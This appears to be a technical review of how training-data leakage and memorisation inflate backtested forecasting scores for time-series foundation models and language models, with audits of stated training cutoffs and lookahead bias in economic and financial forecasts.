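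An advantage equal to 5% of the loss would mean that the model assigned about 10% more probability to the observed value on a typical day. The study could reliably detect only a true advantage of 11.5% or more. The upper limit is below 11.5% because the measured difference was in the opposite direction.

Five other models can serve as a check without adjustment, because their published lists of training data do not include these gauges. These models also had a higher loss on the gauges that Chronos had trained on. Comparing Chronos with them gives a similar upper limit of 5.8%.

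Comparing models by mean absolute scaled error (MASE), which Chronos's developers usually report, would have shown no leakage however much the model remembered. MASE divides a forecast's mean absolute error by that of a simple naive forecast on the earlier data. About 73% of the days were dry, so the model's median forecast was almost always zero, and each larger Chronos model had exactly the same MASE as the smallest on at least 97% of the stretches. Yang and colleagues settled on cross-entropy after seeing this, which is reasonable, but they had not chosen it in advance.

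### Why they rejected newer data as the control

Data recorded after the model's release cannot have been in its training set, so it is the obvious control for data that was. Yang and colleagues collected 1,055 stretches of post-release data, starting in June 2024, from the same pool of neighbouring gauges, but decided not to use them to measure leakage.

Their reason was that rainfall had changed. Before running any model, they checked whether simple statistics of the raw data could tell the groups apart, and set 0.60 as the highest acceptable AUC. The two groups from 2010 to 2014 passed, at 0.535. The newer data narrowly failed, at 0.602 and 0.607.

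The 46-million-parameter Chronos had an average loss of 139.7 on the gauges in its training data, 134.7 on their neighbours in the same years and 124.4 on the newer data. The newer rainfall was easier to predict: its loss was below the neighbours' by about twice the difference between the two older groups. A researcher who compared only the first and last figures would wrongly conclude that training on a series makes it harder to forecast.

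### How many copies a model needs

Yang and colleagues also planted copies of rainfall records in new training data and continued training six released models on it. The data contained 8,000 ordinary stretches and 180 chosen ones, which appeared between one and 32 times each. The models went through the data ten times, so they saw each chosen stretch 10 to 320 times. Some copies were exact, and others were near-duplicates (correlation 0.99) or blends with another series. A copy counted as detectable if the model improved on it clearly more than on 400 stretches it had never trained on.

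| Model | Exact copies | Near-duplicates | Blends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos, 46 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| Chronos, 709 million parameters | 20 | None | None |
| TimesFM 1.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| TimesFM 2.0 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Lag-Llama | 80 | None | 10, but not at higher doses |
| Moirai, small | None | None | None |

The figures are the fewest exposures at which each form became detectable. In a second run, which measured the models after every pass, exact copies became detectable after 8 exposures in the larger Chronos and 9 in TimesFM 1.0. The threshold for exact copies therefore ranged from 8 to 80 exposures, depending on the model. In Moirai, they were still undetectable after 320, even when Yang and colleagues trained it at a faster rate.

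Released models train on each record far less often than this. From the published training procedure, Yang and colleagues estimate that Chronos trained on each day of a gauge's record about once on its own and about six times blended with other series. They put the chance that it trained on a particular 576-day stretch, complete and correctly aligned, at about 1 in 551. The planted copies also made up 19% of the new corpus, whereas a repeated stretch would make up something like one in ten million in real pretraining, and no later training data followed them that might overwrite what the model had learned. These differences suggest that memorisation takes even more exposures in real pretraining, though Yang and colleagues did not test this.

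The evidence on a single exposure is thin because each test used only ten exact copies. After one exposure, one copy stood out for the larger Chronos model and none did for TimesFM 1.0, so the true shares could be as high as 45% for Chronos and 31% for TimesFM. The result is also less reassuring for TimesFM than for Chronos, because the schedule published by TimesFM's developers implies several passes over the training data.

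### Why the results differ

| Experiment | What overlapped with the test data | How often the model saw it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Madrid metro | Other transport series, highly correlated | Not reported | 43% lower MAE |
| S&P 500 | Seven other share indices | 5 to 20 passes | 12% lower MAE in the crash, none afterwards |
| Moirai | Datasets from the benchmark itself | More than one pass on average | 0.04 to 0.34 lower relative error, by model size |
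| Chronos | The gauge's own record | Each day about once unmixed | At most about 5% to 6% of the loss |

The Chronos study is narrower than the others because it only puts an upper limit on the extra benefit of training on a gauge's own record. Its control group consists of neighbouring gauges, which recorded many of the same storms as the gauges in training, with a median correlation of 0.63. The training data also include a reconstruction of the weather on the same days. Any benefit from indirect overlap therefore goes to both groups and cancels out in the comparison, so the study does not contradict the Madrid or S&P 500 result.

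It still gives weak evidence about indirect overlap. A gauge's own record matches the test data perfectly, while a neighbour's can explain at most about 40% of the variance, by the r² rule above. If Chronos had memorized much of these records, it should have forecast the gauges in its training data much better than the others. It did not, so it probably memorized little from the neighbouring gauges either.

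The number of exposures explains part of the gap with the S&P 500 test. The small network went through its training data between 5 and 20 times, and the leaked indices were 1.4% of its series. Meyer and colleagues argue that commercial models are probably more susceptible, since they are larger and their training data are more likely to contain a correlated series. The planted copies are mixed evidence for this. The larger Chronos learned copies more readily, but exposure is much lower in real pretraining, and Moirai learned nothing however many copies were planted.

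The type of event also matters. Meyer and colleagues chose the largest market shock in years, and the advantage disappeared once the shock had passed. Yang and colleagues averaged over ordinary periods of rain. A benchmark that covers many quiet periods would dilute the effect of a leak that helps only in a crisis, but the leak would still badly mislead a researcher studying how a model performs in crises.

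Moirai's results are the hardest to reconcile, because the original model did better on familiar datasets while the planted copies had no detectable effect. Model size may explain this. The advantage on familiar datasets was only 0.04 for the small version of Moirai, the only version in the planting experiment because Yang and colleagues could not train the large one stably. The two experiments also exposed the models to different data. A traffic dataset covers many similar roads over the same months, so a model can learn typical patterns from it without memorising any stretch exactly.

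### Testing on data from after release

Developers now try to avoid direct overlap. *Moirai 2.0* (2025) limits its *GIFT-Eval* comparisons to foundation models with no leakage of test data. *It's TIME* (Qiao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a benchmark built from 50 fresh datasets for the same purpose. These steps alone do not prevent indirect overlap, because the training data can still include a correlated series from the same period.

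Meyer and colleagues therefore want every test observation to come from after the latest training date of any model in the comparison. This is compatible with Yang and colleagues' decision to reject newer data. When several models forecast the same new series, a change in the weather affects all of them, so the ranking is fair. However, comparing one model's scores on old and new data does not separate the effect of leakage from that of a change in the world.

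*A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) ran such a test on 13 forecasting methods, six of them foundation models, using only data from January 2026 onward, after every model had been released. The foundation models won on five of seven groups of series: Wikipedia page views by day, week and month, hourly weather and hourly air quality. A classical method ranked first on electricity, and no method clearly beat the seasonal naive rule on exchange rates. Leakage therefore does not fully explain the foundation models' advantage, which depends on the kind of data.

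*Evaluating Time Series Foundation Models for Electricity Price Forecasting* uses old and new data side by side.

The 2026 paper tests forecasts of electricity prices using a public dataset from a 2014 competition and newly collected prices from 2025. However, one model's developers had not disclosed the dates of its private training data, so the test relies on the model's documentation being older than the test period.

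*Foundation or Formula?* (2026) tests Google's TimesFM-3 on 101 monthly American economic series from January 2025 to June 2026, after the model's training data ends. Its average error (MASE) was 0.607, against 0.540 for an automatically chosen classical autoregressive model, but the difference was not statistically significant. All the methods used an August 2026 copy of the data, so their inputs may include revisions that a forecaster at the end of 2024 would not have had.

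Testing a model on a period after its training data ends does not remove its familiarity with the type of data it was trained on. Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that foundation models had their largest advantage over classical methods on weekly Wikipedia page views, where the best foundation model's error was 28% lower than the best classical method's. That model was a version of TimesFM, which was trained mostly on Wikipedia page views. The TimesFM models ranked on average 0.53 places above the Chronos models on Wikipedia series, compared with 0.09 places on other series.

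This familiarity is not temporal leakage, because page views from earlier years were available to any forecaster in January 2026. The 28% figure is reliable for someone forecasting Wikipedia traffic, but not for a hospital forecasting admissions, which would learn more from a test on a kind of data that the developer excluded entirely from training.

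## Language models trained after the event

Researchers who backtest language models routinely compare a model's scores on questions that resolved before its training cutoff with its scores on questions that resolved after it, and they take a better score on the earlier questions as a sign of leakage. Yang and colleagues rejected the same kind of comparison with newer rainfall because the weather had changed too. Zhang and Stadie show that comparing scores across the cutoff cannot measure how much a score rises when the training text covers the outcome, and they test two methods that can.

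### Scores before and after the cutoff

Their data are 1,646 yes-or-no questions from ForecastBench, a public benchmark that takes questions from prediction markets and forecasting sites. The questions resolved between July 2024 and July 2026, and each comes with a crowd forecast from before the outcome. The score is the difference between two Brier scores,

s = (c − Y)² − (P − Y)²,

where c is the crowd's forecast, P is the model's forecast, and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. If the crowd's forecast is 60%, the model's is 80% and the event happens, s = 0.16 − 0.04 = 0.12. A positive score means that the model beat the crowd.

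Zhang and Stadie first ran the usual check on questions where it should have found no leakage. For each of five leading models, they took only questions that resolved at least 30 days after the model's stated cutoff, split them into an earlier and a later half, and compared the average scores. GPT-5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.5 did better on the earlier half, by 0.044 to 0.061, and every 95% interval excluded zero. The check therefore flagged these four models for leakage, although their training data could not have contained the outcomes. Only MiniMax-M3 passed, with a gap of 0.017.

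Zhang and Stadie attribute the gaps to recency, the legitimate advantage a model has on events close to its cutoff. Training text covers recent months more densely, and a model's knowledge becomes more outdated as the questions move further past its cutoff. MiniMax-M3 had the latest cutoff, January 2026, so its questions covered the shortest period and its knowledge had the least time to become outdated. When Zhang and Stadie scored all five models on that period, every gap fell to between 0.001 and 0.017, and none was significant.

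This second test shows that the gap depends on the period a researcher chooses, but it does not prove that recency is the cause. The questions also change from month to month, and every model would look better on a run of questions that the crowd forecast badly. The usual check is unreliable under either explanation.

The check can also miss leakage. *ORQA* (2026), a test of professional knowledge, reports that 14 of 15 models were at least as accurate on questions with sources from after their training cutoffs as on earlier ones, and treats this as a sign that memorisation is unlikely. But *Test of Time* (2025) found no drop in accuracy after the cutoff on questions that a language model had written from papers known to be in the training data. Whether accuracy drops depends heavily on how the questions were written.

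Similar accuracy on old and new questions is even weaker evidence against leakage if all the events happened before the model's training cutoff. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) examines forecasts of whether cancer trials would finish, grouping the trials by the date their results appeared. Results typically appear a year after a trial ends, so even the newest group consisted almost entirely of trials that had ended before the training cutoff of Claude, one of the models tested. Claude's accuracy was similar in the old and new groups, as it would be if it had memorised all the outcomes.

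Some researchers judge remedies for leakage by how much they narrow the gap in performance between old and new questions. *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) told models to ignore everything they had learned after a given date, which closed only 48% of the gap. Part of the remaining gap may be due to the questions' recency, so the result does not show that 52% of the leakage remained. It is still good evidence that the instruction does not reliably prevent leakage.

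Checking a model's written reasoning for later facts has a similar weakness. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* splits the reasoning into separate claims and estimates how much each claim from after the forecast date contributed to the answer. This can identify only leaks that the model writes down. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, the models built for long reasoning had the largest gaps and the cleanest written reasoning, so a recalled outcome can evidently affect a forecast without appearing in the text.

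### Why more questions do not help

Zhang and Stadie prove that a backtest's scores cannot determine the inflation, however many questions it includes. Let m be the average Brier score that the backtest measures on questions of a given difficulty and date. Let m₀ be the score that the same model would have with legitimate information only, and let L be the reduction that leakage causes. Then

m = m₀ − L,

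where L is zero or more before the cutoff and exactly zero after it. The inflation, B, is the average of m₀ − m over the questions that resolved before the cutoff.

After the cutoff, m and m₀ are the same, so the backtest measures both. Before the cutoff it measures only m. Scores from after the cutoff do not help to find the earlier m₀, because recency may change the honest score in any way. Any m₀ between m and 1 fits the data equally well, since 1 is the worst possible Brier score. All that follows from the scores is

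0 ≤ B ≤ 1 − m̄,

where m̄ is the average measured score on questions from before the cutoff, and every value in the range is possible. If m̄ is 0.15, the inflation could be anything from 0 to 0.85. More questions give a more precise m̄ but do not narrow the range.

The upper limit is unrealistic because it assumes that, without leakage, the model would be certain and wrong on every question. If a researcher instead assumes that the model would do no worse than always answering 50%, which scores 0.25, the range shrinks to between 0 and 0.10. Even then, the data are consistent both with no leakage and with an error that would be two-thirds higher without leakage. Narrowing the range further requires information from outside the backtest.

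### What a partly remembered outcome is worth

A model need not recall an outcome with certainty for its score to improve a great deal. Zhang and Stadie assume that leakage pulls the forecast part of the way from its honest value to the truth:

P = (1 − w) × P₀ + w × Y,

where P₀ is the honest forecast and w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on the true outcome.

Suppose a model would forecast 0.3 without leakage, and the event happens. Its Brier score would be (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49. If the model gives a weight of 0.5 to the remembered outcome, its forecast becomes 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, and its Brier score falls to (0.65 − 1)² = 0.1225. This improvement of 0.3675 is 75% of the 0.49 that perfect recall would give.

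The general formula follows from the fact that the pull multiplies the error by 1 − w. Squaring multiplies the Brier score by (1 − w)², so the gain is

b₀ × w(2 − w),

where b₀ is the honest Brier score. A weight of 0.3 brings 51% of the full gain, and a weight of 0.1 brings 19%.

The other factor, b₀, is the most that leakage can improve the score. If the honest forecast is 0.9 and the event happens, b₀ is 0.01, so even perfect recall improves the score by only 0.01. If the honest forecast is 0.1, b₀ is 0.81 and a weight of 0.5 improves the score by about 0.61. Leakage therefore improves the score most on events to which the model would otherwise have given a low probability, which are also the events users most want it to foresee.

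The formula assumes that leaked text always moves the forecast towards the truth. A mistaken early report that the model has partly memorized would move it away. The 75% figure is specific to the Brier score. When a test counts only right and wrong answers, a weight of 0.5 gives half of the full gain.

### Planting the outcomes

To check these ideas against known leakage, Zhang and Stadie further trained two copies of an open-weight Qwen3.5 model on the same 95 million tokens, mostly from Wikipedia. They mixed in news-style documents about forecasting questions that resolved before a cutoff of April 2026. One copy was trained on documents that stated the outcomes. The other, the control, was trained on the same documents with the outcomes removed, so it learned the background to each question but could not learn the answer.

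Zhang and Stadie used 988 questions in the experiment, after removing those that the original model already answered confidently and correctly. Each question had 0, 1, 4, 16 or 64 planted documents, chosen at random. The inflation, which is the control's Brier score minus the other copy's, was −0.003 with no documents, about 0.01 with one, about 0.04 with 16 and 0.063 with 64.

The background documents also improved the forecasts. On the same topics, the control's Brier score was 0.036 better than the original model's, although its documents stated no outcomes. That is more than half the improvement from 64 documents that did, which confirms that the effect of recency can be large enough to distort a check for leakage.

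With 64 documents, the inflation was 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and 0.128 on the hardest fifth. The formula predicted this rise but overestimated the inflation on the hardest third of the questions. It predicted 0.185 and the measured value was 0.112, because the model made less use of the planted text on questions where it was most wrong.

The "hardest" questions here are those on which the control's forecast turned out worst, so they can't be identified until the outcomes are known. Zhang and Stadie also sorted the questions by how uncertain the crowd had been beforehand. Inflation was then 0.068 in the least uncertain third, 0.068 in the middle third and 0.053 in the most uncertain third, so an auditor who examined only the questions that looked difficult in advance would not have found more leakage there.

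The amounts do not apply directly to released models. The planted documents were concentrated in a small body of text that the model read last, whereas ordinary pretraining covers trillions of tokens, but a major real event also produces far more than 64 articles. Zhang and Stadie also reanalysed Hubble, a set of models that other researchers had pretrained from scratch with test questions inserted a known number of times. One copy of a question raised the accuracy of an 8-billion-parameter model by 1 percentage point, 16 copies by 21 points and 256 copies by 40. Hubble shows the effect of repetition at a larger scale but not of recency, because its questions have no dates.

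### Two ways to measure the inflation

Regression discontinuity tests for leakage by comparing a model's scores on questions that resolved just before and just after its training cutoff. Legitimate knowledge should change gradually across the cutoff, so it should help about equally with questions resolving the day before and the day after, whereas memorised outcomes stop at the cutoff. If a model's average Brier score is 0.12 on questions just before the cutoff and 0.18 on questions just after it, the method attributes the difference to leakage, because recency cannot explain a step of 0.06 over a few days.

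In simulations with strong recency and no leakage, Zhang and Stadie found a step of zero, which is the correct value. In real data, two things can make the step too small. Some outcomes are almost settled before the cutoff, such as the result of an election with one-sided polls, so the model also does well just after the cutoff. Developers may also have collected little text about the last few weeks before the cutoff, so the model has memorised fewer outcomes from those weeks.

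Difference-in-differences uses a second model that cannot have seen the outcomes. The researcher measures how much better each model did on the earlier questions than on the later ones, then subtracts the second model's gap from the first's. This removes any effect, such as that of recency, that is equal for both models. Zhang and Stadie tried this on Qwen3.5, with July 2025 as the dividing date and GPT-5, whose cutoff is September 2024, as the control. Qwen3.5's score was 0.060 better on the earlier questions. Subtracting GPT-5's gap left 0.020, with a 95% interval from −0.063 to 0.074.

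The estimate depends on which model is used as the control. It rose to 0.055 when Zhang and Stadie replaced GPT-5 with GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training ended in 2021. A model that old has little recent knowledge to lose, so recency hardly affects its scores, and subtracting them leaves the effect of recency in the target's scores. Zhang and Stadie had chosen GPT-5 before looking at any results, based on how closely its forecasts matched Qwen3.5's on later questions.

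Four other models also had positive gaps that disappeared or turned negative after the subtraction. Two of them, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GLM-4.7, had significantly negative adjusted gaps, at −0.034 and −0.031. Leakage that helps a model cannot produce a negative gap, so the control probably overcorrected, which could also hide leakage.

Zhang and Stadie used the two trained copies to test the step at the cutoff. Within 90 days of April 2026, the step was 0.052 for the copy that had read the outcomes and 0.012 for the control. The first step was about twice the true inflation, which averaged 0.024 per question. One reason is that 83% of the planted outcomes were "no", and the model learned to answer "no" more often in general. This worsened its score only slightly on the earlier questions, where about 17% of the answers were "yes", but more on the later ones, where 36% were. A researcher should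 therefore not subtract a step from the whole backtest score.

The simple comparison of results before and after the cutoff worked equally well on these two copies, giving 0.053 for the one with leakage and 0.001 for the control. The experiment confirms that the newer method can detect leakage, but the evidence that it works better when recency is strong comes from the simulations and the four models that failed the usual check.

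Zhang and Stadie also tried asking the same question in several wordings and looking for a pattern in the errors. This worked on the planted leaks only after they corrected the models' overconfidence, and on real data the result depended on the correction method.

### An audit of released models

Zhang and Stadie then combined the two methods. For four leading models, they calculated the difference between scores in the 90 days before and the 90 days after each stated cutoff, then subtracted the same difference for two models from other developers, MiniMax-M3 and Claude Opus 4.7. The last column gives the smallest true step that the test would detect 80% of the time.

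| Model | Stated cutoff | Step at the cutoff (95% interval) | Smallest detectable step |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | March 2025 | −0.009 (−0.055 to 0.055) | 0.077 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2025 | 0.022 (−0.092 to 0.066) | 0.111 |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | −0.051 (−0.130 to 0.007) | 0.098 |
| GPT-5.5 | December 2025 | 0.034 (−0.007 to 0.070) | 0.053 |

None of the four steps is significant. But planting up to 64 documents per question produced a step of only 0.052, which is below every figure in the last column. The audit could easily have missed leakage of that size, so it does not rule out leakage in these models.

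The two control models are also worse controls than GPT-5 was in the earlier comparison. Their stated cutoffs are in January 2026, so they may have memorised many of the same outcomes as the models under audit. Subtracting their scores could then make the leakage look smaller than it is.

For GPT-5.5, Zhang and Stadie had a better reference, the live forecasts that ForecastBench archived from two earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5-Mini and GPT-5.1. These forecasts cannot contain leaked outcomes because the models submitted them before the questions resolved. Compared with them, GPT-5.5's backtest forecasts showed a step of 0.078 at its December 2025 cutoff, with a 95% interval from 0.057 to 0.124.

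The estimate rests on 60 questions before the cutoff and 339 after it. It varied with the period chosen, from 0.087 within 60 days of the cutoff to 0.061 within 120 days. It rose to 0.108 when Zhang and Stadie kept only live forecasts made 10 to 75 days ahead. However, they adopted that restriction after seeing an imbalance in the data, and it left only 31 questions before the cutoff. Moving the assumed cutoff 30 days later gave 0.037, close to the 0.036 that a single cutoff in December would produce.

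Steps also appeared at dates where no model had a cutoff. The comparison gave a significant step of 0.030 for April 2026, and the largest such false step across all the checks was 0.048. GPT-5.5's step of 0.078 is larger than any of these, so leakage is the most likely explanation, but part of it may be the same kind of drift. A similar comparison for GPT-5.4 showed no significant step (0.037, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.158).

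As a further check, they applied the first audit's method to LiveCodeBench, a set of dated programming problems with documented leakage. After they subtracted the controls' difference, GPT-4o solved 9.0 percentage points more problems before its cutoff than after it, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 9.5 points more. Both steps appeared at the model's own cutoff. The method did not clearly detect leakage in four newer models, and GPT-5 had a significantly negative step of 11.9 points because the controls improved faster than it did on later problems.

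Developers have since released newer models. *BioStudyBench* (2026) lists stated cutoffs of April 30, 2026 for GPT-6 Astra and June 2026 for Claude Opus 5.5. Zhang and Stadie's questions end in July 2026, so about three months of them would fall after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff and about one month after Claude Opus 5.5's.

### How far to trust a stated cutoff

Both audits depend on the stated cutoff. If a model's training text continues past that date, questions that appear clean can leak. If the text becomes sparse long before the cutoff, a researcher will look for the step at the wrong date.

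*LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) measured language models' training cutoffs from their answers to 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025. Nobody could have answered these questions reliably before the events, which included the score of a tennis match. A second language model rated each answer from 0 to 2, and a statistical method found the dates at which the tested model's ratings dropped sharply.

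| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Measured drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
| Gemma 3 27B | August 2024 | November 2023 | February 2023, May 2024 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | September 2021 | September 2021 | September 2021, April 2022 |

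GPT-OSS-120B's reliable knowledge ended ten months before its stated cutoff. A test for a sudden change in performance at July 2024 could therefore find nothing even if the model had memorised every major outcome of 2022. Asking a model for its cutoff is even less reliable, since GPT-OSS-120B's answer was almost three years too early.

Pęzik and colleagues suggest that several drops in one model reflect separate stages of training. That may be true, but nine developers have models with a drop in February 2023, so a common cause is plausible, such as a change in the mix of questions or in the web text many developers share. *Dated Data* (2024), which Pęzik and colleagues summarise, traced part of the mismatch between stated and effective cutoffs to old pages that keep reappearing in newer web collections.

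A stated cutoff that is earlier than the model's latest training data is the greater danger for a backtest. According to *Re-Search* (2026), DeepSeek says it collected some of the training data for DeepSeek-V4-Flash in about May 2025. *Re-Search* also cites an estimate of July 2025 from *HindsightBench* (2026), an audit that uses only the models' responses. Some developers state no cutoff, including the developers of several models in *BlindToChange* (2026).

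*Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* reports that GPT-4o, when asked directly, answered that it had no knowledge of a 2023 meeting between Presidents Biden and Xi, which was consistent with its October cutoff. When told that its knowledge ran to November 2023, it gave the correct date, November 15. The paper does not count this as proof of later training data, because newspapers had already discussed a November visit in October and the model could have guessed. Later facts can also enter through the instructions that a company adds to its chatbot. Those for Anthropic's Claude app reportedly mentioned the presidential inauguration of January 2025, although the model's cutoff was November 2024.

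Zhang and Stadie argue that the five models' stated cutoffs must be about right, because if one were understated, that model's gap would have remained when they scored all five on the same short period. This argument is weaker for GPT-5.5, because the period began in March 2026 and left out the questions from January and February, which were the most likely to leak if the true cutoff was a month or two later than stated. The tests with shifted dates, which fit a December cutoff, are stronger evidence for that model.

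A model's training cutoff can be no later than its release date, unless the developer changes the model afterwards. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* recommends leaving a few months between the stated cutoff and the first question, or starting from the release date.

Even with a correct cutoff, Zhang and Stadie's rule admits questions that opened before the cutoff and resolved after it. *WorldReasoner* (2026) excludes these by requiring each question to open after the model's cutoff. Among models answering without a search tool, the exclusion affected some much more than others, and the paper concludes that scores that include such questions can substantially overstate the forecasting ability of models with recent cutoffs. Part of the effect may be due to recency or a change in difficulty, since the excluded questions differ from the rest. The stricter rule also leaves fewer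 questions to score.

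## Language models on economic and financial series

Economists usually call temporal leakage in a language model lookahead bias. Economic series suit tests of a model's memory because the same question recurs every month or quarter for decades. A researcher can ask a model about growth in a hundred quarters and compare its answers with those of a model whose training text ended before those quarters.

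### Recalling growth from a date

Arunkumar, Gangadharan and Senthilkumar (2026), in *Reading or Remembering?*, gave language models only the name of a quarter and asked whether the first official estimate of US growth in that quarter was above or below 2% a year. The questions covered 100 quarters from 2000 to 2024, and the score was the AUC.

The comparison used ChronoGPT, a family of small models with one version for each year from 1999 to 2024, each trained only on text up to the end of its year. In the date-limited condition, each question went to a version whose cutoff was before the figure's release, so the answer could not have been in its training data.

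| Model | Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that repeats past outcomes | – | 0.45 |
| ChronoGPT, date-limited | 1.55 billion | 0.48 |
| ChronoGPT, 2011 cutoff | 1.55 billion | 0.64 |
| ChronoGPT, 2024 cutoff | 1.55 billion | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5, smallest | 1.5 billion | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5, largest | 14 billion | 0.79 |
| Mistral-7B | 7 billion | 0.83 |

A model can score an AUC above 0.5 without having memorized the outcomes. The 2011 version of ChronoGPT scored 0.60 on the quarters from 2012 onward, whose outcomes could not have been in its training data. A model that favors "above" for certain years, or for the words "second quarter", will score over 0.5 if growth happened to be strong in those periods.

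Six of the seven newer models still beat the date-limited ChronoGPT significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. That control combines answers from 26 versions, whose scores may not be on the same scale, which could lower its AUC for reasons unrelated to memory. The newer models beat the 2024 version of ChronoGPT, whose text covers every quarter, by 0.02 to 0.19, but none of these differences was significant after the same correction.

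The larger models seem to have memorized which years had strong growth, but they could not reliably separate strong quarters from weak ones within a single year (AUCs of 0.53 to 0.62). Arunkumar and colleagues also asked whether the Federal Reserve raised or lowered interest rates on a given date, but drew no conclusion from the answers. A model from another family, trained only on data from before a set date, scored 0.79 on 31 rate changes made after that date.

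They then tested individual versions of these models, each with a different cutoff. If memory helps, a version with a 2015 cutoff should do better on quarters before 2015 than on later ones. The difference in AUC ranged from −0.19 to +0.12 across five versions, and every 95% interval included zero.

The earlier and later quarters also differ in difficulty, so the study compared neighbouring versions on the quarters between their cutoffs. Only 16 to 20 quarters fall in each gap, and the intervals were 0.61 to 1.08 wide on a score that runs from 0 to 1. These comparisons therefore cannot show whether the small models have memorized growth figures.

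### A nowcast from central-bank statements

A model that remembers growth may still gain nothing from it in a forecast. To measure the gain, Arunkumar and colleagues built a nowcast of US growth and consumer price inflation:

1. At the end of each month from 2012 to 2024, they took 11 economic indicators as agencies had published them by that date.
2. They gave a language model the latest statement or minutes of the Federal Reserve's rate-setting committee and asked about five topics, such as whether the risk of rising inflation was high or low. This gave five numbers.
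3. They predicted the quarter's growth or inflation from the indicators and the five numbers, using a regression fitted to earlier quarters.
4. They scored the prediction against the first official figure.

One study compared the date-limited ChronoGPT with eight models whose training text covered most or all of the period. For growth, these models' root mean squared error ranged from 0.9% higher to 3.4% lower than ChronoGPT's, and every interval for the difference included zero. All eight did worse than ChronoGPT when 2021 was left out, but equally well or better when 2020 was left out. The 2011 version of ChronoGPT, which could not have memorized any of the outcomes, also lost its small advantage without 2021, so memorization does not explain the change.

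Very little can be concluded from this null result for growth, because the test covers 50 quarters and would detect a reduction in error only if it were at least 8.8% to 13.1%. The smallest detectable reduction is inversely proportional to the square root of the sample size, so finding a true reduction of 3.4% would take roughly 80 to 190 years of quarterly data. The nowcast was also a poor base for the test, because it did no better than the average of past growth figures.

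The inflation result is somewhat more informative. The nowcast without any text had half the error of a running average (1.15 against 2.41). No model with later knowledge reduced the error by more than 0.9%, and the intervals exclude reductions above 3.5%. But this holds for one way of filling in monthly figures that agencies had not yet published. Across six versions of the nowcast, the 2024 ChronoGPT ranged from 6.4% worse to 6.5% better than the date-limited one.

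A model's memory of inflation could also affect the nowcast only through five numbers describing the tone of a document, and those numbers did not improve the inflation nowcast for any of the models. We cannot tell from this result what would happen if a researcher asked a model for the inflation rate directly. Faria-e-Castro and Leibovici did so in 2024 with Google's PaLM, but Arunkumar and colleagues point out that its forecasts for 2019 to 2023 fall within the period its training text covers.

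### Share prices and company investment

In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) collected 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about 1,587 companies from 2012 to 2023. They had Llama-3.3-70B, whose knowledge cutoff is December 2023, label each headline as good, bad or neutral for the company's share price.

They then measured memory with a separate question that gives the model only the company, its ticker symbol and a date, and asks whether the share price went up or down that day. The model must answer "up", "down" or "unknown". Their measure, Lookahead Propensity, is the sum of the probabilities the model gives to "up" and "down". If it gives "up" 60%, "down" 10% and "unknown" 30%, the measure is 0.7.

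The paper's clearest example is Kodak, which announced a government loan on July 28, 2020, and saw its shares rise by as much as 318% the next day. Given only Kodak's name and the date July 29, the model assigned a 99.99% probability to "up". The measure was 0.95 or higher for about 23% of company-days before the cutoff. For 2024, it was below 0.0001 on all 7,806 company-days.

The recalled direction predicted the next day's returns by itself, but only in the half of the data where the measure was high. Memory also coincided with better forecasts from headlines. A one-step change in the label, from neutral to good, was associated with a next-day return 0.30 percentage points higher where the measure was 1 and 0.14 points higher where it was 0.

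The average over all days was 0.21 points, so about a third of the apparent skill is associated with recall. This is a rough estimate because the paper's proof covers only whether leakage is present, not its size. The days the model remembers probably also had heavy news coverage, when headlines may matter more for any reader. Running the same regression with a date-limited model's labels would show how much of the pattern comes from coverage.

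Gao and colleagues offer 2024 as a check because the link between memory and accuracy was no longer significant after the cutoff. But their measure of memory was almost zero for every company-day that year, so a significant link was very unlikely. The headline labels worked twice as well in 2024 as before, at 0.44 points per step, so simply comparing the two periods would have suggested that there was no leakage.

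They repeated the exercise with transcripts of earnings calls, using the model's reading of each call to predict the company's investment two quarters later. Memory was much rarer here, with only 0.6% of the 106,994 cases having a measure of 0.95 or more. Its link with accuracy was also weaker (t = 2.01, against 3.64 for share prices).

### Exchange rates

Izadyar (2026), in *AI and Exchange Rate Predictability*, reports skill in forecasting exchange rates, which economists have long found nearly impossible to predict. GPT-4o read 174,820 economic data releases for ten currencies from 1996 to 2024 and judged whether each would strengthen or weaken the currency. The prompts left out the dates. Buying the two currencies with the best recent news and selling the two with the worst gave an annual Sharpe ratio (average return above the risk-free rate divided by its standard deviation) above 0.7.

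Izadyar ran four tests for leakage:

1. GPT-4o guessed the year of each release. Its guesses were right about 5.7% of the time for the average year, against 3.4% for a random choice among 29 years, so it could rarely place a figure in time.
2. GPT-3.5, with a cutoff of September 2021, made the same judgements as GPT-4o, with a cutoff of October 2023. The gap between their average judgements did not change significantly after September 2021.
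3. GPT-4o stated the correlation between inflation or unemployment and the next month's currency returns, 1,000 times for each pair. The answers varied widely and their average was off the true value.
4. GPT-4o recalled whether each currency rose or fell in each month, and Izadyar built a portfolio from the answers. The returns of the original strategy were negatively related to this portfolio's returns.

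The comparison with GPT-3.5 is weak evidence because its regression uses the judgements themselves as the outcome, and a model that remembered returns would judge more accurately without being more optimistic on average. Izadyar also compared the two models' monthly judgements, which stayed highly correlated after September 2021. This is better evidence, but it rests on about two years of data, and Izadyar concedes that such a short gap may hide small differences.

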